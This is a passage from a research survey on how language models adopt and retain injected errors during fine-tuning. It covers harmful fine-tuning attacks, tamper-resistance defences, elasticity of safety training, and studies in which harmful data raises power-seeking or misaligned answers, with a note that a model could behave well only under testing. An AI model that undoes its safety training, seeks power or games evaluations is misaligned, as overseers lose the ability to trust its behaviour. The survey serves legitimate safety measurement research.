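The value before training is worth reporting, both as a baseline and because it may help predict how far what the model learns will spread. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that was trained on a text with a surprising use of the word "vermilion" and then used the word for human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the many measurements taken before training, the probability of the key word best predicted how far it would spread in this way.

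### When the model stops working

A model that has broken down writes few answers that are exactly one too high, so a low adoption rate can mean resistance or ruin. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* illustrates this well. The paper sets four conditions for a defended model, M*, against an undefended one, M:

- Resistance, weak or strong: harmfulness f(M*ₜ) stays at or below a threshold φ during harmful training.
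- Stability: before any attack, M* performs about as well as M on harmless tasks.
- Generalisation: the resistance also holds against harmful examples that the defender did not use to build the defence.
- Trainability: M* still learns harmless tasks about as fast as M.

In a test with wrong sums, f would be the adoption rate and the harmless task would be the control behaviour. Stability and generalisation matter mainly when somebody has modified a model to make it resistant.

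The paper's demonstration used Llama 2 7B Chat and 380 harmful questions with answers, 300 for training and 80 for testing. GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The original model refused most of the questions and averaged 1.22, which the researchers used as the threshold φ. They then trained a defended version of the model on the harmful answers. After 75 steps it still averaged 1.22, so it met the threshold.

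However, the defended model's answers had become incoherent. In the printed sample, it refuses a harmful question at step 0, gives no answer at step 25 and produces strings of disconnected words at steps 50 and 75. GPT-4 correctly rated this text as harmless. The stability condition doesn't exclude this outcome, because it applies to the model before the attack. The trainability result was a clearer warning, since the defended model also failed to learn the harmless task. The researchers present these results as a demonstration of the measurements and say that the results establish neither strong nor weak resistance.

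One remedy is to build capability into the score. At each checkpoint, Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability, and then take the area:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Eleven models were fine-tuned for 500 steps and tested every 100 steps on 100 questions per benchmark. The published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must be averages over the run, like Ā above.

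Safety and capability are multiplied at each checkpoint before the area is taken, because multiplying their averages could give a positive score to a model that was never safe and capable at the same time. For example, a model might be safe but useless for the first half of a run, and capable but unsafe for the second. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. But the product at every checkpoint is zero, so the TRI is also zero.

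The product of safety and capability falls when capability collapses. A Llama 3 8B model with a defence called TAR had an average safety of 0.917, which would look excellent on its own, but an average capability of 0.144. It came last, with a TRI of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Guessing on four-option questions gives an error rate of about 75 per cent, so the 92 per cent behind the safety score probably means that the model often gave no usable answer. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the TAR model was damaged before any attack. It scored about 0.18 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format.

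The main advantage of multiplying safety by capability is that a collapsed model doesn't score well. But a low score can mean either that the model collapsed or that it still works and is unsafe. A working model with a safety of 0.2 and a capability of 0.7 scores 0.14, almost the same as the broken model. When a model collapses in a perturbation test, the test should usually be treated as failed, but a low product would wrongly suggest that the model adopted the error.

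Raw accuracy also favours models that were more capable to begin with. If a model's capability is 0.4, its score cannot exceed 0.4 even if it never learns anything harmful. Dividing capability by its starting value would correct for that. Safety has the opposite bias, because a small model that knows little biology gets the questions wrong and counts as safe. This may partly explain why Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than Qwen3 4B.

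Dahlgren and Muhamed also tested the effect of batch size on Llama 3.1 8B's score. It was 0.314 with batches of 8 and 0.292 with batches of 4, and they conclude that the rankings are robust. The difference is small compared with the full range of scores, but large enough to move that model from fifth place to sixth. Combined scores can also contain noise from every component. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs with identical settings scored 72 and 81 on a combined measure, so the paper does not rank methods by it.

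Hossain and colleagues use a limit instead of a product. For each model and type of attack, they try 40 training settings and report the highest harmfulness among those that lower the model's score on the knowledge test by no more than 10 per cent of its starting value. When they searched for maximum harmfulness without this limit, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent. Someone testing whether a model adopts wrong sums could do something similar by plotting accuracy on unrelated tasks beside the adoption curve and disregarding checkpoints where that accuracy has fallen by more than a tenth. This seems preferable to a product for most purposes because it shows the two quantities separately.

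### After the injection stops

If the experimenter removes the errors from the data at step s and goes on training, retention is the share of the adopted behaviour that remains k steps later:

R(k) = [a(s + k) − a(0)] / [a(s) − a(0)]

For example, if model A falls from 80 to 41 per cent after 400 steps on clean text, its retention is (41 − 2)/(80 − 2) = 0.5.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an early study by Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), followed false facts as a model learned and unlearned them. The researchers wrote five absurd passages, such as one in which clouds are sheep that graze in the sky, and prepared 200 phrasings of each. They added these to the fine-tuning data of PaLM 8B, a Google model, one passage at a time. Each passage had four to six key words. The researchers tracked how often the model correctly predicted those words from the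 preceding text, and the perplexity of the words.

Before injection, the model predicted none of the key words. Accuracy rose during injection, then fell quickly once injection stopped and levelled off. The model still predicted some of the key words 10,000 steps later, even after only ten presentations. When the researchers instead inserted one absurd, false passage every 1,200 steps, perplexity dropped in a visible step each time, and much of the drop lasted until the next insertion. The effect faded much faster for ordinary passages with the same key words and for scrambled versions of the absurd passages.

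Retention therefore depends heavily on when the tester measures it. A measurement shortly after injection would fall in the steep part of the decline, and a later one on the plateau. The study is small, with so few key words per passage that accuracy can change only in large steps. Predicting a word within a passage is also easier than answering a question about it.

More recent work shows how a single late measurement can mislead. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model, and measured how detectable they were afterwards. Saved checkpoints showed that detectability had fallen to between 21 and 82 per cent of its peak by the end of training, with later documents keeping a larger share. Even the 21 per cent is an upper limit, because the checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and missed the true peaks.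 Late documents had less time to fade, but they left a weaker trace to begin with because the learning rate was lower when the model trained on them. These two effects happened to cancel out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end of training. From that measurement alone, the model would have seemed to have forgotten nothing.

A half-life is another way to express retention. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rewrite individual facts in a model's weights, and counted how many later edits it took for accuracy on a fact to fall to half its initial level. When accuracy never fell that far within 500 edits, they reported ">500", which is the right way to treat a censored result. But a half-life does not measure how much the model learned. On Llama 3 8B, the WISE method had a half-life of 52 edits and AlphaEdit had one of 39, but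 WISE had got only 1 in 50 of the newest edits right, compared with 28 in 50 for AlphaEdit. The starting level should always appear next to a half-life or R(k).

Retention also depends on what the model trains on next. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B one invented fact and then ten others. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact when each later fact was taught as a single repeated sentence, compared with 44 to 48 per cent when the later facts were taught through varied examples. The format of the first fact made no clear difference. The researchers note that repeated sentences move the weights further, which may account for part of the effect. A retention figure is hard to interpret without a description of the later training.

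The same study also measured retention by the log-probability of a statement of the fact, scaled so that 0 is the value before training and 1 is the value just after. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about an earlier fact at the end of a sequence of twenty, which is an adoption rate of zero, but median retention on the log-probability scale was still 0.69. A tester who reports only one of these measures should at least say which. The log-probability measure also needs a control, such as the same measurement for a similar statement that the model never trained on, because training on other invented facts might raise the probability of any sentence of that kind.

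## Why would one model learn an injected error more slowly than another?

Suppose two models train on the same wrong sums with the same recipe, and one takes twice as long to reach 50 per cent adoption. Something about the slower model may slow the learning of errors, or it may have given the wrong answers a lower probability before training began.

### The starting probability

A model with a single adjustable number shows how large this effect can be. Let the model have two possible answers to a prompt, one correct and one injected, and let p be the probability of the injected one. The adjustable number z is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the injected one is less likely. If every training example gives the injected answer, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p). With a learning rate η and steps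 so small that training is effectively continuous, z changes at the rate

dz/dt = η(1 − p) = η / (1 + exp(z))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(z) and integrating from the starting value z₀ up to zero gives the time to reach 50 per cent:

t = (1 − z₀ − exp(z₀)) / η

A model that starts at 1 per cent (z₀ = −4.60) needs 5.6 units of time to reach 50 per cent, where one unit is 1/η. A model that starts at 0.01 per cent (z₀ = −9.21) needs 10.2 units, though nothing else differs. When the first model reaches 50 per cent, the second has reached only 2.5 per cent. An experimenter who stopped there would report a large difference in resistance, yet before training both models would have scored zero on a test that takes each model's most likely answer.

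Surprising examples produce larger updates, but not large enough to make up for the longer distance. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the size of the gradient over all of a model's weights is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability, the same factor as in the equation above. That factor is 0.99 at a probability of 1 per cent and 0.9999 at 0.01 per cent, so at the lower probability the update is only 1 per cent larger, while the distance is twice as long. For small p, the time is close to 1 − ln p in units of 1/η, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability adds about 2.3 units. *PriFT* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, similarly uses −ln p under the pretrained model as a rough measure of how much adaptation a token will need.

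Real models behave similarly, at least with true facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their identifier codes. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one of the 50 was correct, the model learned the code in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the other terms. If at least a tenth were correct, it needed 1.0. The model never learned 28 per cent of the codes, so these averages probably count only up to the twentieth and last epoch and understate the gap.

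This evidence is correlational, and the published rates imply that only about 60 terms had a correct sample. Terms with more entries in medical databases were also learned faster, but a correct sample still predicted learning speed after the researchers adjusted for the number of entries. Other work supports the same explanation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that a model fits unknown facts substantially more slowly than known ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models made overconfident wrong predictions about people they had not trained on, and needed many steps of fine-tuning to overcome them.

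The one-number model also assumes that an update moves the log-odds equally far for every pair of answers, which is unlikely. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, called an embedding. If two tokens have nearly parallel embeddings, an update that raises the score of one also raises the other. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive an equation for the gap ζ between the scores of the trained word and its nearest competitor:

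dζ/dt = η(1 − G)[1 − (p₁ − p₂)] − ηR

Here G is the overlap between the two embeddings (1 if parallel, 0 if at right angles), p₁ and p₂ are the two words' probabilities, and R is the effect of all other words. With only two possible words, R is zero and the bracket equals 2(1 − p₁), which gives the earlier equation multiplied by 2(1 − G). Starting from 1 per cent, learning then takes 4.0 units of time if the overlap is 0.30 and 18.6 if it is 0.85, or 4.7 times as long. The paper gives a ratio of 5.7 for the same two overlaps, which doesn't follow from its formula.

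Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested five models on ten hand-picked sentences, using pairs of near-synonyms such as "longing" and "yearning". The loss often fell steadily without the trained word ever becoming more likely than its near-synonym. Neighbouring numbers might behave similarly, so a model might learn to answer 13 instead of 12 more slowly than it would learn an answer further from 12. But Prakash and Dontabhaktuni did not test numbers, and ten sentences are too few to show how common the effect is.

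### Slow to learn, but further to spread

A low starting probability may slow the adoption of an error, but it doesn't keep the error from affecting other outputs. The "vermilion" example came from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, which used 1,320 such texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. In a separate experiment for each text, the researchers inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, then measured how much more probable the keyword had become in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

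The keyword spread if the model had given it a probability below about 0.001 in the text before training, and spread very little otherwise. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The word's general rarity doesn't explain this pattern, because each keyword appeared in 110 texts and the pattern held within each set of 110.

The researchers also tried rewriting the 48 texts that had spread most, adding intermediate steps to make the keyword more probable. The spread fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some decline was to be expected because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but other kinds of rewriting reduced the spread less.

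Why this happens is unclear. Learning a surprising word takes a larger change in its probability, which could spill over into other contexts. In PaLM 2, the word's probabilities in the learned context and in other contexts changed together during training, but in Gemma and Llama they did not. The study measured how much the word spread to other contexts, not how quickly the model learned it, so it doesn't test the derivation above. Together, the two results suggest that a model could seem to resist an improbable error because it takes longer to reach the threshold, yet repeat that error in more unrelated answers than it would a probable one.

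### When the training set also contains correct answers

In most perturbation tests, only some of the answers are wrong. Suppose that a share f of the training sums have the add-one answer, chosen at random, so that nothing in a prompt indicates which kind of answer will follow. The average loss is then

L(p) = −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

The loss has zero slope at p = f, so it is lowest when the model's probability of giving the wrong answer equals that answer's share of the data. More generally, Ji and colleagues state that, apart from a constant, the fine-tuning loss measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the data's.

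At a dose of 25 per cent, a fully trained model would therefore give the wrong answer a probability of 25 per cent. The adoption rate still depends on how the tester turns probabilities into answers. Temperature, T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling:

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7, odds of 1 to 3 against the wrong answer become about 1 to 4.8.

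| How the tester obtains answers | Adoption rate at a dose of 25% |
|---|---:|
| Always take the likeliest answer | 0% |
| Sample at temperature 0.7 | 17% |
| Sample at temperature 1 | 25% |

All three rows describe the same model. Two laboratories could test it and disagree completely about whether it had adopted the error.

The calculation assumes two possible answers of one token each, test prompts like the training prompts, and a model that has reached the lowest loss. A short training run would leave p below f. A long run with many epochs could let the model memorise which sums had wrong answers. Its outputs would then differ between training prompts, and the calculation would no longer hold.

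Correct answers in the training data also slow learning of the error. The equation for z becomes dz/dt = η(f − p), where f is the fraction of answers that are wrong. Raising p from 1 to 10 per cent takes 2.5 units of time if every answer is wrong, and 11.6 if a quarter are. Most of that difference arises because each step contains fewer wrong answers. Counted in injected examples, the two figures are 2.5 and 2.9. Because p never passes f, no model reaches 50 per cent when fewer than half the answers are wrong.

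The formula roughly fits the results for the false facts that Churina and colleagues injected. It does not fit those for the reversed answers of Scaria and colleagues, because if a model has learned to give the error only as often as it appears in the training data, no temperature can produce near-total adoption at a dose of 25 per cent.

### The shape of the loss

Two models can initially give the injected error the same probability, train on the same data and still learn it at different speeds, because the loss responds differently to changes in their weights. A small gradient slows learning because it produces small updates. Curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes along a given direction, also affects the speed.

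The two-weight loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has a curvature of 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. Its condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100. The steep direction limits the learning rate, because any rate above 2/100 makes x overshoot by more on each step. At a rate of 1/100, x reaches its best value in one step, but y covers only 1 per cent of its remaining distance per step and takes 69 steps to get halfway.

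A classical result generalises this. If θₜ stands for the weights after t steps and θ* for the best weights, then with a suitable fixed learning rate

‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

When the condition number κ is large, the factor 1 − 1/κ is close to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks slowly. Some researchers have therefore tried to protect models by raising κ for harmful data.

But the formula only gives an upper limit on the remaining distance. If the example starts with y already at its best value, training finishes in one step, however large κ is, yet the bound would still allow 99 per cent of the squared distance to remain. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the earlier work in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Perturbation tests call for further caution because a model can begin to answer wrongly long before its weights get close to their best values.

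Nguyen and colleagues derive a lower limit on the remaining loss, which is needed to show that learning must be slow. For a small learning rate, the excess loss after t steps is at least (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the starting excess, minus a weighted sum of the squared gradients over those steps, where κ is the condition number. A large condition number therefore guarantees slow progress only if the gradients also stay small. The sum includes gradients from the whole of training, so a tester can't calculate the limit from the starting model alone.

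A plateau, where gradients are small, may not be near the lowest point of the loss. The loss there can exceed the minimum by as much as the squared gradient size divided by twice the smallest curvature. For a gradient of size 0.1, that is 0.005 if the smallest curvature is 1, but 5 if it is 0.001.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B to have both properties on harmful data, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. With only ordinary safety training beforehand, 23.9 per cent of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful, averaged over three seeds. Raising the condition number alone cut this to 20.1 per cent, flattening alone to 10.4, and both together to 3.7. The protected model also learned the harmless part of the data, a set of maths problems, slightly better than the unprotected one, so it wasn't slower to learn everything.

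This supports the claim that flatness matters more than the condition number, but the two are hard to separate here. Calculating a large model's curvature takes too much computation, so the method estimates it from the squared gradients of small groups of harmful examples. Its curvature term therefore also changes the gradients. The theory also assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, but language models have far more complicated losses. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which would cancel some of the effect of a uniformly flat region.

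In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues focus on the largest curvature of the loss because it determines the largest stable learning rate. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the main stretching factors of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers that undo the stretching. The model's outputs stay the same, but its loss becomes much more sharply curved and fine-tuning slows down. Two models can therefore learn at different speeds even if their probabilities for every answer are identical. A trainer who knows enough about the change can undo it, though this makes the model somewhat larger.

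Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the loss would help, because a flatter loss permits a larger learning rate. This conflicts less with Nguyen and colleagues than it seems to, because a plateau slows training at a fixed learning rate, but a trainer who can raise the rate can recover some of the lost speed. A perturbation test with one fixed recipe could therefore find resistance that disappears once someone tunes the learning rate for each model.

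### The pull of earlier training

Ji and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its largest body of training data, which makes later fine-tuning easy to undo.

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A program can compress text with a language model by giving a token of probability p a code of about −log₂ p bits, so lowering the loss also shortens the compressed text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the total length depends mostly on the largest dataset. Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, a small one D₂, such as safety training, and a still smaller one D₃ that disturbs the model. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes faster than its compression of D₁, by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|. If pretraining used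 10,000 times as much data as safety training, compression of the safety data would change roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer one less.

If this is right, a model's resistance depends on where it learned the behaviour that the injected error would replace. Correct addition presumably comes from pretraining and should be hard to train away, while refusals of harmful requests come from a much smaller dataset and should disappear quickly. The same model could then look resistant in one perturbation test and fragile in another.

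The theorem has a serious weakness as an account of fine-tuning. It describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, but fine-tuning normally happens after pretraining, when the pretraining text no longer contributes to the loss. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

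Their experiments give stronger evidence about the speed of return than about resistance. To test resistance, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers that another had written. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the table doesn't report chance variation. The two directions also use different target answers, and one set may simply be more predictable.

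To test the return, which they call rebound, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers or favourable film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then levelled off. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on more text.

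Huang and colleagues later confirmed that models return quickly, including after training on bad advice, where a few steps of good advice removed most of the bad behaviour. They also trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until its behaviour returned to the starting level. The average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.38 in the original model. After the reversal, it was −1.15 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 if it had lasted 1,024. Two other seeds showed the same pattern. Two models that behave alike can therefore differ in how much they retain from earlier training, which a pull towards pretraining does not explain.

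Huang and colleagues attribute the rebound to how concentrated the model's answers are, and their explanation does not involve the amount of pretraining data. In the simplest version of their formula, the force behind the rebound depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers, which is 1 for a single fixed refusal and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones. As predicted, models that had learned narrower sets of refusals lost their safety faster than equally safe models with broader sets, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. The researchers call this consistency evidence because nobody can measure the forces directly in a large model.

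A model may return quickly to its old behaviour without any special mechanism. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppresses old behaviour quickly while the model's internal representations drift slowly. If most of what produced the old behaviour remains, restoring that behaviour should take little training. Elasticity also overlaps with starting probability as an explanation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples and attributes most of the reversion to those whose targets differ most from the model's predictions, which are the examples with a low starting probability.

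My own reading would be that the return to earlier behaviour is well supported, while the compression argument for it is not.

### Which of these causes belong to the architecture?

Very few of these explanations depend on a model's architecture alone. The error's starting probability and the overlap between embeddings both result from all the training a model has had. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni sort their five "architectures" into two classes by their embeddings, but the same design trained on other text might fall into the other class. If a model reproduces errors in proportion to their share of the training data, its behaviour depends on that data, and the measured adoption rate also depends on the tester's decoding settings. Elasticity, if it exists, depends on the amount of data at each training stage, though Ji and colleagues also found a link with model size.

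The shape of the loss is the best candidate for an architectural cause, because the number and arrangement of layers affect how changing one weight alters the output. But gradients and curvature also depend on the current weights and the training examples, and how much they slow learning depends on the optimiser and learning rate. To attribute a difference in learning speed to architecture, an experimenter would have to show that it persists when models of the same design are trained differently.

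There is good evidence that a model that has controlled its rewards in earlier training might not learn an injected error more slowly than one that hasn't. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple game with two button presses. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then reset the optimiser, standardised the scale of the trained weights and taught both copies a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2).

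A second experiment gave the copies the same answers and the same number of rewards during the earlier training, and those whose rewards depended on their answers again learned faster. The model and the game are very small, and the new task involved no false facts. But the copies had the same architecture, and in the first experiment the faster ones started behind on two of the four answer sequences, so a higher starting probability cannot explain their lead on those two.

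## If the answers do not change, has the model failed to learn the error?

A model whose answers do not change has not necessarily failed to learn the error. A tester sees only the answers, which depend on the test conditions as well as the model's weights. When a quarter of the training answers are wrong, the same model's adoption rate can be 0 or 25 per cent depending only on the decoding setting. The system prompt, the wording of the question and the amount of reasoning before the answer can make an even larger difference.

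### The same weights with reasoning on and off

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the clearest example. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct and a subtly harmful answer. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers from 0 to 100 per cent but kept the questions, the number of examples and the LoRA recipe the same. The model trained only on correct answers served as the reference. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, unless this is turned off in the settings, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase.

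Each fine-tuned model then answered 240 held-out medical questions, and a separate language model judged which answers were harmful, which gives an adoption rate. Kaplan also checked whether the training had affected an unrelated tendency by asking 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. The self-interest score is the share of answers in which the model clearly declines, so hedging lowers it.

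| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, Llama | – | – | 26% | 40% | 53% |
| Drop in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop in self-interest score, Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
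| Drop in self-interest score, Llama | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

At a dose of 75 per cent, Qwen's score was 1.2 percentage points below the reference arm's with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points below it with reasoning off. Both tests used the same weights.

When tested only with reasoning on, Qwen appears to resist harmful advice until such advice makes up about nine-tenths of its training set, and it appears far more resistant than Llama. With reasoning off, Qwen appears less resistant than Llama when 75 per cent of the training set is harmful advice, and at 100 per cent the two models give harmful medical answers at almost the same rate.

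The measured harmful-answer rates are probably too low. When Kaplan tested the judging model on answers from the dataset, it flagged only 77 per cent of the harmful ones, though it misclassified none of the correct ones. If it missed the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the 75 per cent model's true rate with reasoning off would be about 55 per cent. The 30.4-point drop is also uncertain. Two later experiments with the 75 per cent model and no reasoning gave drops of 20.9 and 22.9 points, so "20 to 30 points" is a fairer summary.

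### A precise measurement of the wrong condition

The 1.2-point result was not due to a crude test. Kaplan ran a null test, in which every model answered every question twice under the same settings. Both sets came from the same weights, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 pairs, the measured difference in self-interest score averaged 0.6 points, and a typical pair differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 pairs, the number expected by chance.

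A null test of this kind accounts for noise from sampling and scoring, but not for variation between servers or training runs. The unmodified model's score differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and the models tested with reasoning on ran on different servers from their reference arm. Most doses had only one training run, but Qwen had two at the 75 per cent dose. With reasoning on, the second run's score also dropped only slightly, by 2.3 points.

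For the 75 per cent model with reasoning on, the smallest detectable difference in self-interest score was 3.2 points. Kaplan calculated that the null result was compatible with a change of up to 2.9 points in either direction, or 4.3 for the second training run. With reasoning off, answers varied more, and the smallest detectable difference was 6.5 to 8 points in the comparisons that showed little change. For Llama it was 8.3 to 10.8 points. On a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

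More questions would have reduced the uncertainty in these figures. A better judge would have helped much less, because most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models. When the judging model rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. However, extra questions with reasoning on would not have revealed a drop that appeared only with reasoning off.

Averaging across different behaviours can also hide a change. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful answers alone lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions about self-interest, because a behaviour picked for its large effect often shows a smaller one when measured again. On the new questions, the score fell by 12.1 points.

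### How much reasoning it takes

To find out what the reasoning contributed, Kaplan cut it off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. At the 75 per cent dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop in self-interest score from 20.9 points to 4.7, although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. At 100 per cent, the same number of tokens reduced the drop from 39.8 points to 20.4, and higher token limits left a drop of about 16 points.

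Kaplan next replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, which was a row of dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. An earlier attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers then discussed the trip. At the 75 per cent dose, the drop was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. Filler therefore seemed to reduce the drop a little under half as much as real reasoning did. This result is weak, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was clear in only one of the four comparisons.

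One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers immediately. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Part of the effect also comes from a ceiling, since reasoning raised the reference arm's score from 84.4 to 96.7 per cent and left less room for models to differ, but this is too small to account for a drop of 20 to 30 points. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation.

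The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions. At the 75 per cent dose, the reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, and fewer than 2 per cent of replies combined bad reasoning with a good answer. But Kaplan checked the judging model only on answers, and reasoning that weighs both sides is harder to label.

Discarding unfinished replies may have hidden some of the change. When a model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again, and the discarded replies may have included some of the worst ones. The reference arm ran out of tokens at least once on 30 per cent of questions, and the model trained only on harmful answers did so on 40 per cent. When Kaplan cut long reasoning short instead, a drop of 4.4 points remained at the 75 per cent dose even with 4,096 tokens.

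Reasoning does not always suppress what a model has learned. Slocum and colleagues trained a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on documents that asserted false facts, then lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced the share of answers that agreed with the false facts. In one example, the model noted that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F, which the documents had falsely called best. Perhaps documents teach a fact in a way that depends less on the form of the answer, but the two experiments also differ in model and subject, so they can't settle this. Testing with reasoning both on and off is safer than assuming which setting will show more of the error.

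### Readings from inside the model

Kaplan also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, using a method other researchers had published. The method finds a direction in the activations that separates responses showing a trait from responses that do not, then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that direction. For the power-seeking trait, the full shift was that of the Qwen model trained only on harmful answers. Qwen moved 20 per cent of that distance at a dose of 25 per cent, 49 per cent at 50 and 71 per cent at 75. With reasoning off, the self-interest score had also fallen by 71 per cent of its full drop at the 75 per cent dose.

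This agreement is good evidence that the weights had changed in step with the dose, but weaker evidence about what the change was. Correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by roughly double the extra shift from harmful answers, yet it did not lower the self-interest score. Without the reference arm, harmless training would have looked alarming on this reading. Two runs that were identical except for their seeds also differed by up to about 20 per cent of the full shift on some traits.

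Kaplan's results come from two fairly small models, one training set size and one recipe. The questions looked like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved well in tests could have passed them. Within the self-interest set, the drops were no smaller on questions that looked more like a test, but this doesn't rule out deliberate concealment.

### When the behaviour depends on the prompt

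The system prompt can hide a learned behaviour as effectively as reasoning can. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0 per cent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code. These are averages over three seeds.

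In inoculation prompting, the trainer leaves the unwanted answers in the training set but adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for those answers. When later given ordinary prompts without the instruction, the model shows less of the unwanted behaviour than a model trained without the instruction. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

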